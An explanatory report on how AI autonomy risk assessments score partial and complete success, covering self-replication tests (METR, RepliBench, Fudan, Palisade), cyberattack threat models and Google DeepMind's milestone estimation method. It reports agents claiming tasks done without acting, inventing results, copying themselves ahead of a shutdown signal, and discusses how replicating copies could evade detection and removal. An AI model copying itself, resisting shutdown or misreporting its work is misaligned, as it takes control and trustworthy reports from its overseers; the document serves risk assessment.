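# Partial progress and sustained completion in AI autonomy risk assessments

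## Partial and complete success in tests of autonomous AI

AI autonomy risk assessments try to establish how much an AI system could do without human help, and how much harm could result. AI companies run them on new models before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and non-profit groups such as METR also run them. The system tested is usually an agent, which is a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each turn, the model receives an observation and proposes an action, such as a web search or a command on a server. A tool then carries out the action and returns the result to the model. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) adds to this description a memory and a checker that can reject an action before it takes effect.

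Agents often get far into a dangerous task before failing. An agent might find the flaw in a server, break in, and then lose the password it needed for the next machine. Whether that run was a near miss or a plain failure matters a lot to the assessment, but a pass rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### What an evaluation records

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines the basic terms. A task has fixed inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at it is a trial, the transcript is the full record of the trial, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A grader (a piece of code, another model or a person) then scores the transcript, the outcome or both. The transcript can differ from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

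End-to-end completion means that the agent finishes the whole task in one attempt, without help. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to 507 office tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Each task has a list of checks scored 1 or 0, and the grade is the product of those scores, so a single wrong, missing or extra change to the records reduces it to zero.

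An agent makes partial progress when it succeeds at some steps of a task but does not finish it. Evaluators measure this by counting how many milestones, or checkable intermediate results, the agent reaches. The count depends heavily on how they define the milestones. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, credit a milestone only when the evidence for it appears in the transcript; trying the right action is not enough. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used a looser standard. When the task was to list the ten most-read BBC stories of the day, they counted it as "partially completed" if the agent retrieved any correct title from the news homepage.

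### Three paths to harm

Risk assessors choose their tasks using a threat model, which sets out the steps that must happen for an AI capability to lead to serious harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which describes two rounds of testing. The developer first checks whether the model has all the skills that a scenario requires. The second round, which tests whether the model could enable the scenario itself, happens only if the model has all of those skills. The developer acknowledges that a real catastrophe would also involve many factors outside the model, so even the second round covers only one part of the path to harm.

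Autonomous replication is the threat model in which an AI system obtains resources, copies itself to new machines and keeps running without human help. Kinniment and colleagues at METR broke it into four abilities the agent needs: making money, using it to get computing power, installing its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and supporting software on new systems, and noticing when a plan has failed and switching to another. They left out stealing the weights from the developer, since someone else may already have leaked them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that people launch on purpose from those that copy themselves on their own initiative, which face additional barriers.

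Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a pipeline in which researchers think up and rank ideas, design experiments, write and debug code, gather data and analyse the results, which then suggest new ideas. AI may take over one stage or all of them. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by September 2026 some staff at leading companies were delegating all their coding to AI, although GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe AI's ability as varying by stage, strong on structured work that uses tools but fragile on new ideas and scientific judgement.

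*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) adopts a seven-stage model of cyberattacks that the arms maker Lockheed Martin developed before today's AI existed. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), secures lasting access (installation), opens a channel to control it remotely (command and control) and carries out the attack's goal, such as copying files (actions on objectives).

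### One set of runs, five scores

Suppose an agent attempts a task with eight milestones ten times. Three runs finish. The other seven all stop after the sixth milestone.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress | Share of milestones reached | 82.5% |
| At least one success in three (pass@3) | Whether a few tries are enough | 71% |
| Success on one attempt (pass@1) | End-to-end completion | 30% |
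| All three succeed (all-3) | Consistency | 0.8% |
| All ten succeed (all-10) | Consistency over a longer series | 0% |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and all-k success, often written pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and all-k success is p^k. Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate both measures by counting groups of k runs. Suppose three of ten runs succeed. The ten runs contain 120 different groups of three, of which 85 (71%) include at least one success and one (0.8%) consists entirely of successes. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the all-k measure for customer-service agents, gives the formulas for both counts. These estimates are right on average over repeated evaluations. Substituting the observed 30% success rate for p would instead give 66% and 2.7%.

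Real agents' scores vary just as widely depending on how success is counted. Li and colleagues ran each of their office tasks 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts, but it completed 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20) and only 10.93% on all 20. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of tasks on all 20.

If Opus had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on about one task in 3,500. It did so on nearly half the tasks, so it must complete many of them almost every time and others rarely. An average over different tasks is therefore not the chance of success on any one of them, and raising it to a power does not give the chance of repeated success.

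### The arithmetic of long tasks

One of AISI's simulated network attacks has 32 steps. If an agent gets each step of a single task that long right 95% of the time, and any failure ends the run, its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. On average, it completes about 15 of the 32 steps, or 48%. Small changes in the per-step success rate have a large effect on the chance of finishing, which rises to 72% at 99% per step and falls to 3% at 90%.

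If the agent notices every failure and retries that step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.9975^32, or about 92%, even though the agent is no better at any single try. If it notices only half of its failures, the chance is 43%.

These sums rest on four assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

The calculations assume that each step's result is independent of the others, but mistakes in agent runs can "propagate and compound", as Anthropic puts it, and a wrong note made early may spoil ten later steps. The calculations also assume that every step is equally difficult. If 31 steps never failed and one succeeded 19% of the time, the total success rate would again be 19%, but a single retry would raise it only to about a third, while a person doing that one step for the agent would raise it to 100%.

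Fixed order means that there is one route through the task, when an agent may well find another or skip a step.

The assumption that the agent notices its errors is perhaps the most doubtful. Many of the failed runs that Li and colleagues recorded ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, and nothing in the tool calls showed that the job was wrong or incomplete.

The last assumption is that an agent can retry without penalty. Xu counts retries among the hidden costs of agents, and defenders may have seen an intruder's first attempt before the second begins.

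Some measures don't count steps, such as METR's time horizon, which expresses a task's length in human working time. Others, such as Google DeepMind's milestone method, multiply the probabilities of passing successive milestones to estimate the chance of rare successes.

### False reassurance and false alarm

An assessment can be wrong in two ways. It can give false reassurance when an agent fails the whole task but is close to being able to complete it. It can raise a false alarm when an agent has the separate skills but never combines them, and the assessor counts the skills as if the agent had combined them.

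Shao and colleagues report a result that could have given false reassurance. An agent had to find a value on a small simulated network, carry out some other actions and then use the value again. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the value in only 6 of 15 runs and finished 5 of those, so most of its failures came from not finding the value rather than from poor memory. It kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been looking through the others. The experimenters then sent it a short message saying which services used which protocol, and in matched runs sent a message of the same length with no useful content. With the hint, the agent found the value in 95.4% of runs, against 65.5% without it, and completed the task in 94.3%, against 64.4%. An assessor who looked only at the original score of 5 out of 15 would have badly underrated the agent. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, from the next generation,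 the same hint had the opposite effect.

Faulty tests also produce false reassurance. AISI warns that a pass rate alone can underestimate what an agent can do, because bugs can interfere with its work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several instances, including a scoring bug in a METR task suite that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. It also lists errors that inflate agents' results, such as agents finding the answers to hacking challenges on blogs.

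A phishing test that Kinniment and colleagues ran in 2023 shows how partial success could cause a false alarm. Their GPT-4 agent researched a person and wrote a personalised email. Each step looks worrying in isolation, but the agent had researched a different person with the same name as its target. Across the harder tasks, the agents made plausible plans and completed many individual steps, but could not get past the difficulties that came up.

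This kind of gap may not last. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI systems could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* described publicly available models that had completed a self-replication pipeline in experiments. Success rates on AISI's own self-replication tests had already risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though these rates are not the probability that a model would replicate in the wild.

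Product testers and risk assessors have reason to weigh the two errors differently. A product tester wants to know whether customers can depend on the agent, and Anthropic recommends all-k success for that purpose. An agent that issues the right refund three times out of four is a poor product. A risk assessor has to consider attackers who can retry after a failure, and an agent with the same success rate is a good tool for them.

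The stakes also differ. If safeguards would prevent a harm that costs a thousand times as much as they do, they are worth having once the chance of that harm exceeds 0.1%. Companies have reasoned in roughly this way about biological and chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold, though its tests had found no definitive evidence that it had.

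False alarms can still do harm. The same report notes that overly broad restrictions on AI in cybersecurity may slow the spread of defensive tools. Assessors also need some idea of how far the agent is from completing the whole task, because if "we could not rule it out" were enough by itself, almost any partial success would justify almost any restriction.

### Four questions for a partial success

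Four questions help in judging how much risk partial success indicates: whether someone else can supply the missing steps, whether one failure ends the attempt, how many resources further attempts require, and whether unfinished work already does harm.

An agent's failure at one step of a task matters less when a person can do that step for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cyber operations in which people break the work into subtasks and step in when the AI system makes an error, and it warns that tests understate the risk when an agent fails at something a human could easily handle. For example, being unable to rent a server matters less for a self-copying agent launched by a criminal, who can rent the first one, than for the same agent acting on its own initiative. The type of step also matters, because a novice cannot help with one that only experts can do.

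Whether one failure ends the attempt depends mostly on the environment. A researcher whose experiment crashes loses an afternoon, but a clumsy command inside a company's network may end an intruder's whole operation. Pass rates do not measure this difference. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code, and both score zero.

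Cheap attempts can make up for a low success rate. At 19% per run, ten independent runs give an 88% chance of at least one success, and Kong and colleagues put the cost of a fully automated research paper as low as $15. But the runs have to be independent, and an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail all ten. Someone also has to recognise the successful run, which is harder for a laboratory sorting through a hundred machine-written papers than for an intruder, who knows at once when a break-in has succeeded. Repetition can also work against the agent when every attempt must succeed. An agent surviving on rented servers must pay the bill every month, so all-k success is the closer measure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k is also not an upper limit on what further training could achieve.

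Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from AI is that it reduces the resources needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. Finding an unknown software flaw can take experts months, so an agent that does only this already makes attacks easier, even if it cannot carry out the rest of the attack. Research automation is probably similar, since a company whose agents write the code works faster even if people still choose all the experiments. Replication is closer to all or nothing. An agent that earns money but never copies itself has not partly replicated, although it has done some harm if it earned the money by fraud.

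## Autonomous replication tested skill by skill

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested AI agents on the skills involved in autonomous replication. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and had each attempt 12 tasks once. The easiest was finding a password in a file system. Others included making a phone call through an online service, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and getting the open model GPT-J running on a rented server. The hardest, which the researchers thought were nearly as difficult as replication itself, were carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to it and retraining a language model to handle longer texts.

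The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four agents found the password, two made the phone call, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the day's most-read BBC stories. One agent completed all four of these tasks, and no agent finished any of the other eight. The GPT-J task most resembled an agent installing its own weights. One agent got partway through it by setting up a large server and copying the relevant code onto it. Another failed because it did not save the key to its server.

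Many of the failures had little to do with the subject of the task. For one of the agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended with it stuck in a loop, repeating something that had already failed. Agents invented results, such as the names and email addresses of a company's new employees. They misread errors, concluding that a password was wrong when their own code was at fault. They also poorly understood their own situation. One agent, whose task was to make sure that its own program always restarted after a crash, issued a command that would have killed that program if it had not been running on a different machine.

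The researchers chose tasks that were easier than replication, so an agent capable of replicating should pass most or all of them. Failure was therefore much more informative than success would have been, and the researchers concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate. For most tasks they also gave the agents working accounts, because agents often failed to open accounts themselves. If every task had begun with a sign-up page, scores would have been low on all of them, then jumped on all of them once agents learned that one skill. However, providing accounts meant that most tasks left out an obstacle that a real replicating agent would meet.

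The researchers cautioned that problems such as loops might be removed by better scaffolding (the program that runs the model and gives it tools) or by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless rather than to replicate. Without further tests during training, the results also gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, trained with perhaps 100 times as much effective computing power.

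### RepliBench

Two years later, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* covered the same subject far more thoroughly. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. It started with an AI system replicating across the internet, asked what that would require, and kept dividing the answers until each was small enough to test. This produced 20 families of tasks in four domains. The institute gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. Google DeepMind had already tested some of these skills in its self-proliferation tasks.

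| Domain | What the agent must do | Example task | Where models stood in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks | Good with providers' websites and cryptocurrency; failed every identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Copy weights to another server past security measures of varying strength | Struggled with the more realistic defences |
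| Replicating onto compute | Run itself on new machines | Create copies across a network that can then do the same | Struggled to set up a robust copy from scratch |
| Persistence | Keep its access and stay out of human control | Build a system for controlling many machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled to make a deployment last |

The institute tested seven models. The best model had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest variants counted. Models failed most clearly at the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity document. They often tried to draw the document with simple graphics code. The institute expected newer image generators to help with this soon.

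Models sometimes failed for reasons other than lack of skill. They identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early against instructions. In other runs they reported finishing a task without having done anything. Kinniment and colleagues had replaced the agent's refusals with a sentence agreeing to continue, ten times in the phishing run alone. If evaluators leave refusals in place, the score reflects the model's willingness as well as its ability, and it may understate the danger from a version retrained to comply.

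### From separate skills to a chain

An agent can score above 50% on pass@10 with a low success rate per attempt. If every attempt at a task has the same independent chance of success, pass@10 reaches 50% when that chance is only 6.7%. Suppose, for illustration, that replication required one task from each of the four domains and that an agent had a 6.7% chance per attempt on each task. It would complete all four on the first try about once in 50,000 runs. If it could attempt each task up to ten times, and could tell when it had succeeded, its chance of completing all four would be 0.5^4, or about 6%.

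The same score can also come from an uneven record, as with the office tasks. An agent may always solve half of the tasks in a family and never solve the other half. Its chance of success in the real world then depends on which half real tasks resemble. The drop from 15 families to 9 on the hardest variants suggests that difficulty explains at least part of the pattern. So an assessor cannot use a pass@10 score to estimate how likely an agent is to complete the chain without the results for each task and each attempt.

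When skills are tested separately, evaluators also prepare the server, the account and the files before each task. When the tasks are chained, the agent starts each later stage with whatever it left from the previous one, so a server may be half-configured or a key may be missing. If the agent reported success at one stage without having acted, it would start the next with that work undone.

The institute said explicitly that passing every component would not guarantee replication, but that a model that cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot replicate. A developer can use the second claim to argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. But the claim holds only if each task is necessary, and some may not be. An agent that breaks into other people's computers does not need to pass a cloud provider's identity check, and a human accomplice could pass the check for an agent that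 does. A model whose weights anyone can download does not have to steal them. Failing one task rules out only the ways of replicating that require it, so the finding about identity checks is reassuring mainly about agents that act alone and pay for their computing power.

Scores on these tasks rose quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the reported increase from 5% to 60% covers 11 of the 20 task families, and two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The best models did well on simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) but struggled with the later ones (copying themselves to new machines and keeping access). The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several stages in sequence undetected. It had found no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

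The later stages probably matter more to an assessor, since people can supply the money and the first server. Staying hidden and running for months would let an agent continue without people.

### The red-line claim of December 2024

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) had already reported that agents built on two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could complete the whole replication task without human help. "Red line" is a term from international statements on AI safety, which list self-replication among the few abilities that AI systems should never have.

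The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. They ran ten trials with each model and restored the machine to its original state after each one. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine trials and the Llama agent in five. These rates are rough because there were so few trials, with 95% confidence intervals of about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen and 19% to 81% for Llama.

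The agents showed some persistence and skill. A run could take more than 30 steps. In one, the agent tried to check whether a network port was free, found the three usual tools missing, and wrote its own program, which took about seven rounds to get right. The failures resembled those of 2023. In three trials the Llama agent did not work out how to replicate, and in some cases it did not realise that its copy needed a running language model. One agent suspected a conflict with its own model's process, killed the process, and so ended its own run.

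The experiment covered an easy part of one of RepliBench's four domains. The agent did not have to extract the weights, which were already in its working folder with the scripts for starting the model. The machine had eight high-end graphics processors and room for two copies, so the agent did not have to find or pay for computing power. No defender was looking for the copy or trying to remove it. Pan and colleagues say that in an earlier experiment an agent copied itself to a second computer on a local network, which is closer to the real problem. However, the ten-trial success rates come from the single machine.

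The paper also describes two more threatening scenarios. In the first, an agent copied itself before being shut down, because the experimenters had added code that instructed it to do so when the shutdown signal arrived. In the second, they asked an agent to copy itself and pass the instruction on to the copy. Agents succeeded at least once in each scenario, but the paper gives no success rates.

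Pan and colleagues acknowledge that other threat models require an agent to earn money and obtain its own hardware, and they leave those to future work. They argue that their task was about as complex as the ones OpenAI and Google had used when they reported that their models could not self-replicate. This is a fair challenge to the two companies' reassurances, because weaker models succeeded here with slightly better scaffolding, which prompted the agent to list what it did not know and to plan three steps ahead. As Kinniment and colleagues had warned, a failed test may reflect the scaffolding more than the model.

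The larger claim does not follow. In its follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the group described its work as the first to test self-replication end to end, whereas earlier researchers had tested subtasks. The agents completed the whole task they were given, but it began with the weights and hardware in place and ended when a copy started running. That is roughly one subtask of the replication that METR and the AI Security Institute had in mind. An assessor who took 90% as the chance that a Qwen agent could survive on the internet would be raising a false alarm.

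### Longer chains in 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in 2026, extended the chain by one stage. The agent had to break into another computer, then set up a working copy of a model there, along with the program that ran it. An agent built on Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, depending on the type of security flaw. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33%. Among the leading closed models, GPT-5.4 also reached 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%. A successful copy could then attack another machine in the same way.

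The highest rates came from the two closed models, which copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* notes. Opus 4.6 thus installed a different, weaker model on the new machine. To replicate itself, Opus would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which the test did not cover. The Qwen agents did copy the model they ran on, so their lower rates are the better measure of self-replication. The Decoder also reports that the best result rose from 6% to 81% in a year.

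Security specialists questioned how well the results would apply to real networks. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* cites Jamieson O'Reilly, who thought the test environments were weakly defended and that ordinary monitoring would matter considerably. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* ranked the threat below ransomware and stolen passwords for now, but saw it as a sign of where those threats are heading. Both objections concern whether a copy persists once it starts and what it can reach from there. Palisade's success rate counts working copies, so it does not measure either.

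*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examined a different route, through cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. These devices are numerous and often poorly secured. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. One model with only 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the chain from end to end.

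The tests were missing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), and this simplification matters. But small and large models were tested under the same conditions, and comparing them supports treating partial success as an early warning. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The steps that small models can already do would be a reasonably good guide to how soon danger might arrive, though a poor guide to present danger.

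### Why a low success rate might be enough

A single copy of a model on a stolen server can do only limited damage. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) attributes serious harm to a population of agents that obtain resources, use them to run more copies, and continue until there are too many for anyone to remove. Kinniment and colleagues had already argued that thousands or millions of copies running for years could improve their own software or train more capable successors, and that even crude crimes such as blackmail and ransomware could do great harm at that scale.

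PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. METR nonetheless gave low priority to a separate test threshold for rogue replication and focused on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. There is a good case for this choice, because most of the failures described above, such as loops and lost keys, are failures of general competence, and an agent that overcame them would be more dangerous in many ways besides replication.

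When the harm depends on a population of copies, the success rate of one attempt matters less than the number of successors each copy leaves. Suppose each copy makes ten attempts to replicate before someone shuts it down, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. Each copy then leaves two successors on average, so the average population doubles every generation and passes 1,000 after ten generations. A copy has only about a one in ten million chance of succeeding ten times in a row, but growth requires only that the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts be greater than one. With ten attempts, that means a success rate above 10%. Palisade measured rates of 6–19% for Qwen3.5-122B, which span that threshold, though only on machines with known flaws.

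Chance could still end the process early. In the illustration, 11% of copies leave no successor, and a line that starts from a single copy eventually dies out about 16% of the time. If someone deliberately launched ten copies, the chance of every line dying out would be very small.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but copies with the same weights and instructions tend to fail at the same obstacles. Suppose that success depends entirely on the network a copy lands in, and that all ten attempts succeed in one network out of five and none succeed in the other four. The success rate is still 20% and the average is two successors, but 80% of copies leave none, and a line that starts from one copy dies out about 83% of the time. Copies that all rely on the same software flaw are even more vulnerable, because a single repair can reduce their success rate to zero.

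Detection has a similar effect. Suppose each attempt in the original example also has a 20% chance of alerting a defender, who shuts that copy down before it can try again. The average number of attempts falls from ten to about 4.5, and the average number of successors to 0.9. The population now shrinks, although the agent is as skilled as before. Defenders who have seen one copy may also recognise the rest, and closing one payment account or blocking one address could stop many of them at once.

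This makes the number of attempts before detection as important as the success rate, but the tests above measured only the success rate. The number of attempts would also vary greatly with the route. A cloud provider can cut off every server on an account in an afternoon. Zhou and Freeman point out that a population on household devices would have no central point to shut off, though they expect it to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. If each doubling took three days, defenders would have about two months before one copy became a million.

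## Google DeepMind's milestone method for estimating rare successes

Suppose an agent completes a dangerous task once in a thousand runs on average. An evaluator who runs it ten times has a 99% chance of seeing only failures, which is also what an agent that could never complete the task would produce. The evaluator would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and each run of a long task can last hours.

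Much higher success rates are easy to miss too. In experiments from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in ten still has a 43% chance of failing eight runs in a row. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs between them on each of the 83 tasks and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The experimenters attributed these successes to the extra runs, not the modifications.

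Low failure rates matter when many agents are running. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people had agents running at once, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could produce many failures.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated how likely an agent was to complete a task it had never completed, based on its success at parts of the task.

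### Ten tasks, none completed

Some of their tests covered self-proliferation, Google's term for roughly what METR calls autonomous replication. The easiest task was installing a Bitcoin wallet, and another was setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. *Gemini* (2023), the report on Google's first Gemini models, had already reported that the agents were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a later family of open models, gives fuller figures for ten tasks with 45 milestones in total.

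| Model | Tasks completed end to end | Tasks with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone of two tasks but completed neither, which is possible because the testers ran each milestone separately.

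### Three estimates

The simple estimate of an agent's success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of runs, s/N. It is unbiased, but if the true rate is p, an evaluator needs 1/p runs on average to see one success.

The milestone method divides the task into n milestones, M1 to Mn, and multiplies the success rate at each by the success rate at the next:

P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1)

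The vertical bar means "given that the agent has passed". To measure P(M3 | M2), for example, the testers start the agent at the third milestone as if it had already passed the second. Phuong and colleagues prepared these starting points from a "golden" solution written by a person. The formula assumes that an agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in order.

Suppose an agent passes five milestones at rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its estimated chance of passing them all is 0.0012, or one success in about 830 runs. If the evaluator ran the whole task 100 times instead, the observed success rate would be zero 89% of the time. Otherwise it would be at least 0.01, which is about eight times too high. With 100 runs at each milestone, which takes about as much effort as 100 full-length runs, the typical error falls from 0.0035 to 0.0005.

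Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that dividing a task into milestones never increases the estimate's variance, a measure of how widely it scatters around its average, if the formula's assumptions hold. The plain estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Dividing both variances by p²/N leaves 1/p − 1 for the plain estimate and the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1) over the milestones for the milestone estimate, where pᵢ is the success rate at milestone i. In the example, these are 832 and 17.8. The proof omits some small terms, but the result still holds when they are included, and the milestone estimate's variance in the example is then 44 times lower.

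With only ten runs per milestone, the agent in the example has a 44% chance of failing all ten runs at one or more milestones, which makes the whole product zero. Phuong and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian version, which starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at each milestone, then updates on the results. Ten failures out of ten give an average estimate of 1/12 instead of zero.

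On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra both failed all ten runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the reported upper bound on the chance of completing the task as below one in 2,700, with 97.5% credibility. If the 40 short runs had instead been 40 failed runs of the whole task, the same analysis would have given an upper bound of about one in 12. The milestone bound is so much lower because the method assumes that the agent must get past four separate obstacles. If the testers had divided the task into eight milestones and seen ten failures at each, the bound would have been far lower still, though the agent would have been no less capable.

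Where an agent could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues turned to expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the model proposes N possible actions, and the testers sort them by how probable the model finds them. A human expert then picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Over a run in which the expert picks positions i₁, i₂ and so on up to iₖ, the estimated chance of success without help is

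P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

The factors for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and the factors for all positions add up to 1, as probabilities should. If the expert picks positions 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 over five actions, multiplying their factors gives an estimated success probability of 1 in 576, which corresponds to 9.2 bits of help.

If even an expert could not steer the agent through a milestone, the last resort was to estimate its chance of success from the probability that the model would write out the golden solution itself. This estimate counts only one of many possible solutions, so it can be many orders of magnitude too low.

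### A test against known success rates

To check the estimates' accuracy, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that agents completed often enough for the true success rate to be measured. They used ten tasks, four of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The tasks involved running Python code, using a computer terminal, and solving logic and maths problems. Agents built on GPT-4o attempted six tasks, and agents built on GPT-3.5 attempted the remaining four.

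The researchers ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. They started later milestones from states that the agent had reached in its own successful runs, not from a golden solution. They scored the whole runs both strictly, requiring the right value at every milestone in order, and loosely, requiring only the right final answer. For expert best-of-N, they did three runs per task, with 16 proposals for each action.

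| Task | Milestones | Right final answer | Every milestone right, in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 2 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 2 | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 2 | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
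| Scavenger hunt through files | 5 | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Analyse food sales | 2 | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 3 | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volumes | 2 | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under the strict score, where the measured success rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task. Under the looser score, the measured rate was outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low on all ten.

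Two of those seven misses, on the marathon and Collatz tasks, were smaller than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. The misses on the scavenger hunt and the freon task were far too large to be sampling error.

These results provide little evidence about rare successes, because only the script task had a low success rate. On the other nine tasks, the agent got the right answer at least 25% of the time, so an evaluator would not have needed the milestone method. On the script task, the estimate was 30 times too low. The measured 3% success rate rests on three successes, but even a cautious reading puts the true rate at about 0.6% or more, twice the upper end of the estimate's interval. Still, one task is weak evidence for any general correction to the method's estimates.

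### Missed routes and overpriced help

The milestone product estimates only the chance that an agent succeeds by the testers' route, and the method treats the chance of success by any other route as zero. On the freon task, 91 runs ended with the right answer but only 58 of those also passed every check along the way, so the formula leaves out successes that made up a third of all runs.

Agents can leave the expected route in simple ways. On one maths problem, the testers expected an agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour. One of Google's tasks required the agent to sign up for an online data service and then install web software, but the opposite order would have worked just as well. An agent may also guess an intermediate answer, or do the work correctly and forget to submit it.

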